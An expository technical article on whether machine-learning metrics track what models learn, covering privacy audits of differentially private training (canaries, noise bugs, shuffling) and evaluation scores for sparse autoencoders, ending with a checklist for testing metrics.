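Developers calculate the privacy figure for a privately trained model from the noise level, the sampling rate, the number of training steps and an allowance for failure. The formula doesn't use the model's weights, and developers can know all four inputs before training begins.

### What epsilon promises

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records, and an outsider tries to use the model to find out whether one patient's record was among them. Researchers call this attack *membership inference*. Anyone who can reconstruct a record from the model can also tell that it was in the training data, so a defense against membership inference also protects against reconstruction.

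*Differential privacy* limits how well any such attack can work. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, often $10^{-5}$, and $\varepsilon$ is the *privacy budget*. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and each further computation on the same data uses more of the budget.

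The formula limits the attacker's success when $S$ is the set of models for which the attacker answers "member". If the attacker wrongly answers "member" for 0.1% of models trained without the record, the attacker can correctly answer "member" for at most 0.12% of models trained with it at $\varepsilon = 0.21$, 0.27% at $\varepsilon = 1$, and 2% at $\varepsilon = 3$. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 3,000 and the limit is above 99.9%.

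Developers often accept such large values because stronger privacy lowers accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The best private models reached about 60% accuracy at $\varepsilon \approx 1$ and needed $\varepsilon \approx 8$ to pass 80%, while models without privacy exceed 99%.

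### Clipping, noise and random batches

The standard method of private training is *DP-SGD*, differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Each step has three parts:

1. The program draws a random batch, which each example joins independently with probability $q$.
2. It computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each example and *clips* it, which means shortening any gradient longer than $C$ to length $C$.
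3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise, divides by the batch size $B$ and updates the model.

With learning rate $\eta$, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\sum_i \mathrm{clip}_C(g_i) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\Big).$$

If $C = 1$, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and a gradient of length 0.4 stays as it is. One example can therefore shift the sum by at most $C$. This maximum shift is the *sensitivity*, and the noise has to be large enough to hide it.

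A program called a *privacy accountant* then converts $\sigma$, $q$, $\delta$ and the number of steps $T$ into $\varepsilon$. The exact calculation is complicated, but a rule of thumb in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) implies that, roughly,

$$\varepsilon \propto \frac{q\sqrt{T \log(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}.$$

Halving the noise doubles $\varepsilon$, and so does training for four times as many steps. The formula doesn't include the trained model, so $\varepsilon$ fits the definition of a fixed reading. It increases during a run because the number of steps $T$ grows, but it increases at the same rate whether or not the model is memorizing records.

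The figure can also change when the model doesn't, because a better proof can lower it years after training has finished. According to Nasr and colleagues, adding up the budgets of all the steps gives an $\varepsilon$ far above 10,000 for an accurate neural network, while better proofs give values below 10 for the same algorithm.

### An implementation that claimed 0.21

In 2022, a new method called Backpropagation Clipping reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a reported $\varepsilon$ of 0.21, beating the state of the art by a factor of 30. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) tested the claim with an *audit*, which attacks the training method and calculates how large $\varepsilon$ must be for the attack to succeed as often as it does.

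They took a digit from the test set, gave it a wrong label and drew a checkerboard pattern in one corner. Auditors call such a planted example a *canary*. They trained 100,000 models on MNIST with the canary and 100,000 without it. Training on the canary should lower a model's loss on it, so the attack classified the canary as a "member" of the training set whenever that loss was below 2.64. This happened for 4,922 of the models trained with the canary and 174 of those trained without it.

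The ratio of these counts is 28, whereas $\varepsilon = 0.21$ allows a ratio of about 1.23. To allow for luck, Tramèr and colleagues used confidence limits, a true positive rate of at least 4.491% and a false positive rate of at most 0.274%. This gives

$$\varepsilon > \ln\frac{0.04491 - 0.00001}{0.00274} \approx 2.79,$$

more than 13 times the claimed value. The chance of an error in this bound is below one in ten billion. A thousand models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

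The program added too little noise. Training software usually averages the loss over a batch, so each example's gradient reached the clipping step already divided by the batch size of 4,096. The code applied the full clipping limit to these smaller gradients, so one example could shift the result by the full limit. But it set the noise as if the division came after the clipping, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. The reported $\varepsilon$ stayed at 0.21 because it depended on the intended ratio of noise to sensitivity, not on the noise the program added.

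Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes. They suggest a simple check that a batch's gradient is no longer than the batch size times the claimed sensitivity. The faulty code failed it. Correcting the noise made the model significantly less accurate, so the bug explains at least part of the remarkable result.

### Auditing every update

An audit that uses only finished models yields one observation per model. Nasr and colleagues instead observe every update, which the theory behind DP-SGD allows an attacker to do. They insert a canary gradient that is zero except in one coordinate, where it equals the clipping limit. At each step, they measure the noisy gradient sum in that coordinate. After rescaling, the measurement averages 0 without the canary and 1 with it, with Gaussian noise in both cases.

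An audit needs far fewer observations when the shape of the noise is known. In one test, the standard method needed 100 million observations for a tight bound, while a method based on the noise's Gaussian shape needed 1,000. Every training step supplies observations, so two training runs are enough.

Nasr and colleagues then planted three faults in DP-SGD code that claimed $\varepsilon = 1.27$:

- **Clipping after averaging.** The code clipped the batch's average gradient instead of each example's. Earlier audits found a violation but put $\varepsilon$ below 10, whereas the new one showed that it was above 35.
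- **Repeated noise.** The random number generator could start from only 100 different seeds, so there were only 100 possible noise vectors. The new audit and one of the earlier ones caught this. A similar mistake had appeared in the official DP-SGD example for JAX, a widely used machine learning library.
- **Too little noise.** The new audit detected a violation when the true $\varepsilon$ was 1.57, which corresponds to noise about a fifth too small. The earlier methods still missed the fault at 2.17.

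The accountant would have computed 1.27 in all three cases. However, these audits put the canary in every batch to test the noise and clipping, so they would probably miss a fault in how the program chooses its batches.

### Shuffled data with a guarantee for random sampling

Accountants usually compute the privacy figure as if each example joined each batch independently, a method called *Poisson subsampling*. Many programs *shuffle* instead, putting the whole dataset in random order and cutting it into equal batches. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) analyzes shuffling because practical implementations use it. Shuffling avoids fetching random records from a large dataset on disk, and its equal batches suit software that runs fastest on fixed-size inputs.

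But the guarantee for Poisson subsampling doesn't carry over to shuffling. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy methods for collaborative training, states that the privacy gain from subsampling requires true sampling. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), Annamalai, Balle and colleagues explain that developers often shuffle but report the $\varepsilon$ for Poisson subsampling, because nobody knows how to compute a tight guarantee for shuffling.

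A simple example shows how equal batch sizes help an attacker. Suppose every example contributes −1 to its batch, except the target, which contributes +1. In batches of 100, the target's batch totals −98 and every other batch totals −100. If a blank record replaces the target, that batch totals −99. The attacker has to distinguish −98 from −99 through the noise, and can use the known total of the other batches as a baseline. Under Poisson subsampling, batch sizes would typically vary by about 10, which would obscure a difference of 1.

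Annamalai and colleagues audited 101 combinations of settings from two published projects, using a simplified version of DP-SGD in which the auditor controls every gradient. They found a substantial gap in about two thirds of the combinations. The table gives the largest gap for some of the datasets.

| Dataset | Claimed $\varepsilon$ | Audit's lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 6.24 | 6.39 |
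| Places-365 (photographs of places) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 3.00 | 12.73 |

The gap also appeared in actual training. For a small image classifier with a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 1.0, the audit found a lower bound of 3.46 on the actual $\varepsilon$ when the model trained on batches of 100. With batches of 1,000, the bound was 0.96, so the audit found no violation. The auditor in these tests set one gradient in each batch. A weaker auditor that could set only the target's gradient would have missed the problem, because every bound then fell below the claimed value.

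Training leaks more when the data is only partly shuffled than when it is fully shuffled. Some programs shuffle only within a small buffer to save memory, and others form the batches first and then shuffle the order of the batches. With a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the lower bound on the actual $\varepsilon$ was 0.29 for a buffer of 1,000 records out of 10,000, and 1.00 for shuffled batches. A search of public code for ordinary, non-private training found 290 files that batched before shuffling and about 10,800 that shuffled first.

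The model's accuracy may not show which sampling scheme the program used. *Less Random, More Private* (2026) searches for a better scheme than Poisson subsampling. It cites earlier findings that Poisson and a more evenly balanced scheme produce equally good models when the noise and the average number of uses per example are the same.

### Auditing language models

Training thousands of copies of a large language model is impractical, so recent audits put thousands of canaries into one run. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models on emails from the energy company Enron. Their canaries were emails that a Gemma model wrote at a high sampling temperature, which made them unusual but still somewhat like real ones. They put 3,000 canaries into the training data and kept another 3,000 out. For each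 canary, they measured how much fine-tuning had raised its probability.

Without added noise, the 12-billion-parameter model memorized the strangest canaries so well that the test separated the two groups perfectly. The audit took about 10 minutes on 32 chips, compared with four hours for the fine-tuning. However, with ten copies of each, the canaries replaced 6.4% of the training examples, and many copies of the strangest ones made the model somewhat worse at predicting real emails.

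Mitchell and colleagues then trained the 1-billion-parameter model with DP-SGD and a tiny amount of noise, $\sigma = 1/256$. They express privacy as $\mu$, where telling the two datasets apart is at least as hard as telling a Gaussian with mean 0 from one with mean $\mu$, both with variance 1. If an example takes part in $k$ steps, the calculation is

$$\mu = \frac{\sqrt{k}}{\sigma}.$$

For an example used in all 2,700 steps, $\mu$ is about 13,000. With a more realistic five steps it is 572, which still rules out practically no attack. The audit's threshold for concern was 1.35, equivalent to catching 75% of members with 25% false alarms. Only the new canaries exceeded it, so an audit using any of the older types would have missed the leak.

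In a shorter run, this small amount of noise clearly reduced the measured leakage, even though the calculated worst-case $\mu$ was still 9,300. The calculated figure can greatly overstate a particular model's leakage, or greatly understate it when the code has a bug.

Other work strengthens audits. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) raised the lower bounds for some private image classifiers severalfold by optimizing the canaries. Canaries designed on a small non-private model also worked on larger private ones. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) audit with a single run in which the auditor sees the updates. They obtain tighter bounds than earlier one-run methods, which lost information by reducing each canary's signal to a yes-or-no guess.

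A good audit should take little compute, test the whole program without modifying it, and give a bound close to the true privacy loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no method yet achieves all three for DP-SGD.

Developers can also look for bugs without attacking the model. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) run a program on two datasets that differ in one record, and make every noise-adding step return the same output both times. If anything else in the program changes, private data has leaked into a part that should not depend on it. They also compare the inputs to each noise-adding step. If these differ by 2 and the code declares a sensitivity of 1, the noise is too small. The test takes little computing and, unlike an attack on the finished model, shows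 where the fault is. It helped them find 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries. The 2022 bug was a wrong sensitivity, so this kind of test could probably have caught it.

### The case for epsilon

None of these failures refutes the theory, because the faulty programs and shuffled training used algorithms that the proof does not cover. When the proof's assumptions hold, $\varepsilon$ is a worst-case guarantee. It limits even attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no experiment could establish.

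The calculated $\varepsilon$ is also nearly exact when an auditor has all the access the guarantee assumes. For a CIFAR-10 model with a calculated $\varepsilon$ of 8, Nasr and colleagues obtained an estimated lower bound of 7.09 when the auditor saw every update and inserted gradients. With the same type of network, an auditor who could only add an image to the training data and examine the final model obtained a lower bound of about 1.6. Outsiders may learn much less when the developer keeps the intermediate updates secret, or the second attack may have been too weak.

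### What a lower bound can show

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) explains that if an audit's lower bound exceeds the claimed $\varepsilon$, this is evidence that the claim is false. The strength of that evidence depends on the confidence level. A lower bound below the claimed $\varepsilon$ doesn't confirm the claim. Tramèr and colleagues note that if their canary had failed to expose the bug, another canary might still have exposed it.

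The bound also depends on the auditor's settings and choice of attack. If an audit trains 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without, and the attack never makes a mistake, the standard calculation at 95% confidence still cannot give a bound above about 5.6, however much the models leak. Mitchell and colleagues audited a set of synthetic emails written by their fine-tuned model. An older attack, which counts pairs of neighboring words, gave an estimate of 0.16 for $\mu$. When they trained a second language model on the same emails and tested it for the canaries, the estimate was 2.50.

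Developers can lower the audit's result without changing the calculated $\varepsilon$. Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that scores each example using the privately trained model and removes outliers. They proved that the filter leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged, and it reduced accuracy only slightly. Canaries tend to be outliers, so the filter removed them, and the lower bounds from a broad set of standard audits fell to about zero. The filter also lowered the bounds for canaries designed to get past it, and ordinary examples were less exposed with the filter than canaries are without it. Modi and colleagues suggest that either the filtered method leaks less than the theory predicts or existing audits are too weak to detect what it leaks.

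## Sparsity and interpretability scores of sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study the concepts inside a language model can't check their methods against known answers, as privacy auditors can by planting a canary, so they rely on indirect scores. For the *sparse autoencoder*, a popular method, designers often choose the sparsity score in advance, and several other scores change surprisingly little when researchers remove much of the learning.

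### From activations to latents

At each layer, a language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an *activation*. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 entries. An entry rarely corresponds to a single concept. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model represents each concept as a direction in activation space, which lets it represent more concepts than there are entries. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

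A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $z_j$, most of them zero, and its decoder uses that list to rebuild the activation:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j.$$

Each position in the longer list is a *latent*, and $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$. An autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B might have 73,728 latents. Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Researchers hope that each latent will match one *feature*, a concept that the model itself represents, so that people can read the few active latents as a description of what the model is processing.

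### L0 as a setting

*L0* is the number of latents that are active (not zero) at once, usually averaged over many tokens. The older design adds a penalty to the training objective,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|,$$

where the designers choose $\lambda$. L0 then depends on the activations and on what the autoencoder has learned.

A *TopK* autoencoder instead keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Its L0 is $k$ whether it has found every feature or none, so L0 is a fixed reading. L0 can be slightly lower if fewer than $k$ latents are positive. *BatchTopK*, a common variant, keeps the largest latents across a batch of tokens. The count can then differ between tokens, but the average during training is still $k$.

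Unlike a TopK L0, a penalty-based L0 can carry information about the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations in which 11 features were active on average, and trained *JumpReLU* autoencoders on them. JumpReLU is a newer penalty-based design with a learned threshold for each latent. L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths.

Researchers usually compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0. With TopK, the L0 axis shows a value that researchers set, much as the KL axis did in the plots for best-of-$n$ sampling. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that the autoencoder with the lower error at a given L0 does not always have the better features, although the comparison assumes that it does.

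### Why a low L0 produces the wrong features

Suppose a model has two features, "animal" and "dog", with directions at right angles. Each feature has a strength of 1 when active. Of all tokens, 40% have only "animal", 40% have both, and 20% have neither. An autoencoder has two latents but can use only one per token.

If the latents match the two features, the autoencoder rebuilds the animal tokens perfectly. For the dog tokens it can include only one of the two features, which leaves a squared error of 1, so the average error over all tokens is 0.4. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then replace the "animal" latent with a mixture of 0.6 parts "animal" and 0.4 parts "dog", rescaled to length 1. With this latent, the autoencoder rebuilds the animal tokens slightly less accurately and the dog tokens much more accurately.

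| Latents | Error on animal tokens | Error on dog tokens | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "dog" | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Mixture and "dog" | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| "Animal" and an equal mixture | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row goes beyond their example, where the second latent stays at "dog". If that latent instead points midway between the two features, it reconstructs the dog tokens exactly, and the average error is zero even though no latent stands for "dog". L0 is the same in all three rows.

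Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the problem is general. If some inputs have more active features than the autoencoder has active latents, a small step away from the correct latents lowers the error. In a simulation with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, they set the autoencoder's L0 to 5. The trained autoencoder's latents were mixtures of features, yet its error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder with the correct latents. On a plot of error against L0, the wrong autoencoder would therefore look better.

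Latents also mix features that rarely occur together, but with a negative sign. A latent for French poetry, for example, might contain a negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature. Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, though many latents were still correct. The damage from a low L0 was harder to undo. The autoencoder learned the correct features when L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when it was raised from 2 to 11.

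### How to choose L0

If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measure the average similarity between all pairs of the $h$ latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|.$$

The cosine is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. In the animal example, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is 0 for the correct latents, 0.55 for the second row of the table and 0.71 for the third, so it detects the mixtures that the error rewards.

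To use $c_{\text{dec}}$, a developer trains autoencoders at several values of L0 and looks for the point below which it rises sharply. In the 50-feature simulation, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the sharp rise began below an L0 of about 200. Autoencoders near that value also did best at *sparse probing*, a test of whether a few latents are enough to detect a known concept. Most of the public autoencoders in the paper's survey had an L0 below 100.

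Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the method has limits. Some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. There may also be no single best L0, because at an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma-2-2B seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

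Other scores do depend on what the autoencoder has learned. The most popular is automated interpretability. A language model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a description of the latent, such as "words about measurements". The same model or another one then uses the description to predict where the latent will be active in other passages. The score measures how accurate these predictions are.

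Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked these scores against a null model, a system with the relevant learning removed, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK autoencoders with $k = 32$ on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the autoencoders for the random and trained models had similar interpretability and reconstruction scores. The gap was wider for the smallest models. Both groups scored far above a control that replaced every token with fresh random noise.

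A random transformer gives each word a fairly consistent activation, so an autoencoder can learn a very easily described latent that is active only on the word "file". To detect this, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens. A latent active on one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08 nats. In trained models this entropy rose from layer to layer, which suggests that later layers have more abstract features. In the random copies it was generally lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers.

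Defenders of sparse autoencoders replied on social media and in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, whose full title ends with "dead salmon news", a reference to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. Leo Gao, who helped develop TopK autoencoders for language models, blamed the evaluation methods and bet that latents from random networks would be much worse on inspection. Another participant noted that the three sample latents from random models in the paper's appendix were each active on a single token. The thread also quotes a similar test from 2023, in which Anthropic used a one-layer model with random weights and found many single-token latents and others it could not interpret.

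The two sides disagree less than the thread's title suggests. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, and Gao does not defend the average score. Both positions fit the token entropies, which differed between trained and random models although the interpretability scores did not.

### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and removed learning from the autoencoder. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three baselines:

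- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions stay random, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction may change, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random, so training can adjust only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents become active.

The baselines scored close to the trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). A causal edit might swap latent values between "Paris" and "Tokyo" so that the language model places Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The causal editing score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts unchanged.

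These figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on everything. The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
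| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature found in training. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so 0.6 allows substantial learning. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a learned component of at most 0.31. The causal editing score fell only to 0.68 and the one-latent probing score to 0.64, so their conclusion does not depend entirely on the looser limit.

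The frozen-decoder baseline still has a fully trained encoder, and probing uses only the latents' activity, which comes from the encoder. The baseline's probing score of 0.69 therefore doesn't show that random latents detect concepts almost as well as learned ones. The frozen-encoder baseline is a fairer test of that, and its score of 0.64 is roughly 60% of the way from guessing (0.50) to the trained autoencoder's score.

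An edit that changed nothing would average about 0.5 on causal editing, because it would fail completely on the first part of the score and succeed completely on the second. Averaged over three runs, the autoencoders in one frozen-decoder setup on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.50 on probing, yet they scored 0.485 on causal editing. The fully trained version scored 0.527, so on that model the test hardly separates a working autoencoder from a broken one. On Gemma-2-2B the range is wider, but the frozen decoder's 0.55 is still much closer to the score for doing nothing than to the trained 0.72.

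Unlike L0, which is fixed, these scores respond to learning, but often so weakly that noise can obscure the response. Over three runs per setup, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one autoencoder repeatedly with different random seeds. On the standard one-latent probing test, two single-run scores had to differ by at least 0.035 to count as reliably different, which is more than the headline probing gap of 0.03.

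### When a fixed count helped

A simulation by Korznikov and colleagues complicates the case against fixing L0. They created 3,200 random features in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, a design with nested sets of latents, recovered almost none. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

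L0 was useless as a measurement here, since TopK and BatchTopK had the same average L0 even though TopK found nearly every feature and BatchTopK found nearly none. But it seems to have been valuable to limit L0 strictly on every input, as TopK does, rather than only on average, as BatchTopK does. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the strict limit leaves fewer alternative ways to reconstruct the activations during training.

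The advantage shrank in a harder version where some features were thousands of times more common than others. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones. All four explained 71% of the variance, so explained variance did not reflect the difference either.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had better results with BatchTopK, which recovered all 50 features in their simulation once L0 was correct. Their features were at right angles to each other in a space with 100 dimensions, whereas the other simulation had 32 features for every dimension. The correct L0 may be enough only when features are well separated.

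On real activations, frozen versions of TopK scored nearly as well as the trained version, and the same was true of the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage was an artifact of the simplified test. They may be right, but if frozen autoencoders can score well without finding the model's features, similar scores don't show whether TopK found more of them. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

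### Same sparsity, same error, different latents

In another experiment, autoencoders learned different latents while their L0 and error stayed almost the same. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders with $k = 64$ on GPT-2 from five random starting points. They ranked the latents by how much removing each one harmed the language model's predictions. Only 6.4% of the top 50 had a close match in another run, so most of the latents that looked important depended on the starting point.

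They then added a penalty on the size of the latents' values. The share with a match rose to 94.9%, while L0 fell from 64.00 to 63.47 and the error outside the activations' dominant direction fell from 0.1394 to 0.1387. A developer watching only L0 and this error would have had no reason to prefer the second set of latents.

The instability comes from a few extremely large values in the activations, which cause most of the variation to lie along one direction. An autoencoder can rebuild that direction with one latent or with many combinations of several, and TopK has no preference among them. The same direction distorts the variance explained. If it accounts for a share $w$ of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

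$$\text{reported error} \approx (1 - w) \times \text{error in everything else}.$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The reported error was about 890 times smaller than the error outside that direction, so if the latter rose by 10 percentage points, the reported figure would change by about 0.01 points.

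Delisle and Tan recommend computing the error without the dominant direction. They also remove that direction before training and add it back to the output. In the affected models, the share of top latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

### Later metrics and a stronger test of learning

L0 also counts a barely active latent the same as a very active one. With $k = 4$, the active latents might have values of 25, 25, 25 and 25, or of 97, 1, 1 and 1. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) define a latent's *dominance* as its share of the total activity. Each latent's dominance is 25% in the first case, and the largest latent's is 97% in the second. Across the autoencoder families they examined, a lower L0 tended to go with higher dominance. Lowering L0 may therefore concentrate activity in a few latents without making them purer.

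The most dominant latents were also harder to interpret and more redundant. Average interpretability scores can easily miss this because they usually come from a small random sample. Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 of 73,728 latents, and a sample of that size has less than a 3% chance of including any of the ten most dominant ones. Zhang and Wang's alternative, DAME, is an interpretability evaluation that accounts for dominance.

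Chanin's audit found that some established scores fail in other ways. Two tests in the standard benchmark, SAEBench, remove selected latents and measure the effect on classifiers. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained. On artificial data with known features, one of these tests ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of five. Its one-latent form could separate single-run scores that differed by 0.004, which should be enough to show whether the small gaps between frozen and trained autoencoders are real. Even this version had trouble ranking closely related autoencoders.

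Learned latents clearly beat random ones on at least one practical task. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used learned latents to match items across formal systems, such as the same theorem written for two proof-checking programs. It compared public autoencoders with a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct match, so a perfect score is 1.

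| Matching task | Random dictionary | Learned latents |
|---|---|---|
| Lean to Metamath theorems | 0.146 | 0.661 |
| Lean to HOL Light theorems | 0.349 | 0.898 |
| Lean to Isabelle theorems | 0.865 | 0.961 |
| Programs in seven languages | 0.417 | 0.464 |

The gap was largest where the two notations looked least alike. This doesn't contradict the results from the frozen baselines, which all had some trained parts. The result also depends on giving more weight to latents that are rarely active. Without that weighting, the learned latents scored 0.095 on the Metamath task, lower than the random dictionary scored with the weighting.

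## How to test a metric before relying on it

Korznikov and colleagues removed part of the learning from autoencoders, scored what was left, and found that some scores depend little on learning. Developers can run this test and four others before using a metric to make any decision.

| Test | What it needs | The metric passes if | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | The code, the formula and a list of settings | Something that depends on the model remains, and a penalty's average gradient is not zero | Hours of work, almost no computing |
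| Planted failure | Several healthy runs and several with a deliberate fault | The reading shifts by at least twice its run-to-run spread | Several short training runs |
| Null model | A copy with the relevant learning removed | The reading falls to its chance level, or far below the trained model's | From minutes to another full training run |
| Controller's effort | A list of everything that adjusts itself | A known disturbance shows up in the log | One extra number per step |
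| Outside reference or second measure | A frozen copy of the original model, fixed prompts and a measure that training does not use | Both measures move in the same direction in a trial run | One forward pass over a sample at each checkpoint |

A metric can pass all five tests and still be a poor guide, because the tests show only that its reading can change when the behavior does. Checking the formula comes first because it takes little effort and can make the other tests unnecessary.

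### Working through the formula

The developer starts from the code, since the software may not compute what the paper defines. They write out the calculation, replace each intermediate quantity with its own formula, cancel whatever cancels, and sort the remaining symbols into settings and quantities that depend on the model. If only settings remain, the reading is fixed. When Tan and colleagues worked through the per-step entropy of image generators, only the noise schedule and the number of dimensions remained. Their calculation takes a few lines and needs no trained model, so it could have been done before the first run.

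A penalty needs a further check, because its value can depend on the model while its average gradient is zero. For a model with two or three possible outputs, the developer can calculate the average gradient by hand. To check the training software itself, the developer freezes the model, samples many outputs and averages the penalty's gradient over them. In the two-outcome model used earlier for the K1 penalty, the gradient from one sample has a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4, so an average over 1,000 samples is accurate to about 0.01. That is enough to distinguish a correct penalty, which would average close to 0.198, from K1 in the loss, which would average close to zero. A large model's gradient has billions of entries, most of them noisy, so it should help to look only at the component along the line from the reference model's weights to the current ones. For small drifts, this component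 is positive if the penalty pulls the model back toward the reference.

The settings need checking too, because a limit in a configuration file may have no effect. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe software that limits how much an AI agent can spend and checks whether its work is finished. In their own project, they found six limits that a reader could see but that nothing enforced.

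Hardware engineers encountered a similar problem in the 1990s. In *model checking*, a program tests whether a design satisfies a written specification in every situation the design can reach. For example, a specification might require that an acknowledgment follow every request. A design that never produces a request satisfies this specification, even if the design cannot send acknowledgments. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, trace the problem to a 1994 paper that called it "antecedent failure". Engineers now call it *vacuity*. Researchers at IBM reported in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

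The standard way to detect vacuity is to replace part of the specification and run the check again. If $\varphi$ is the specification and $\psi$ is a part of it, then $\varphi$ passes vacuously when

$$\varphi[\psi \leftarrow x]$$

still passes for every possible replacement $x$. Nobody has to try them all. If $\psi$ occurs only once, it is enough to try "true" or "false", whichever makes the specification harder to satisfy. Replacing the acknowledgment with "false" gives the requirement that something impossible must follow every request, and only a design without requests can pass that.

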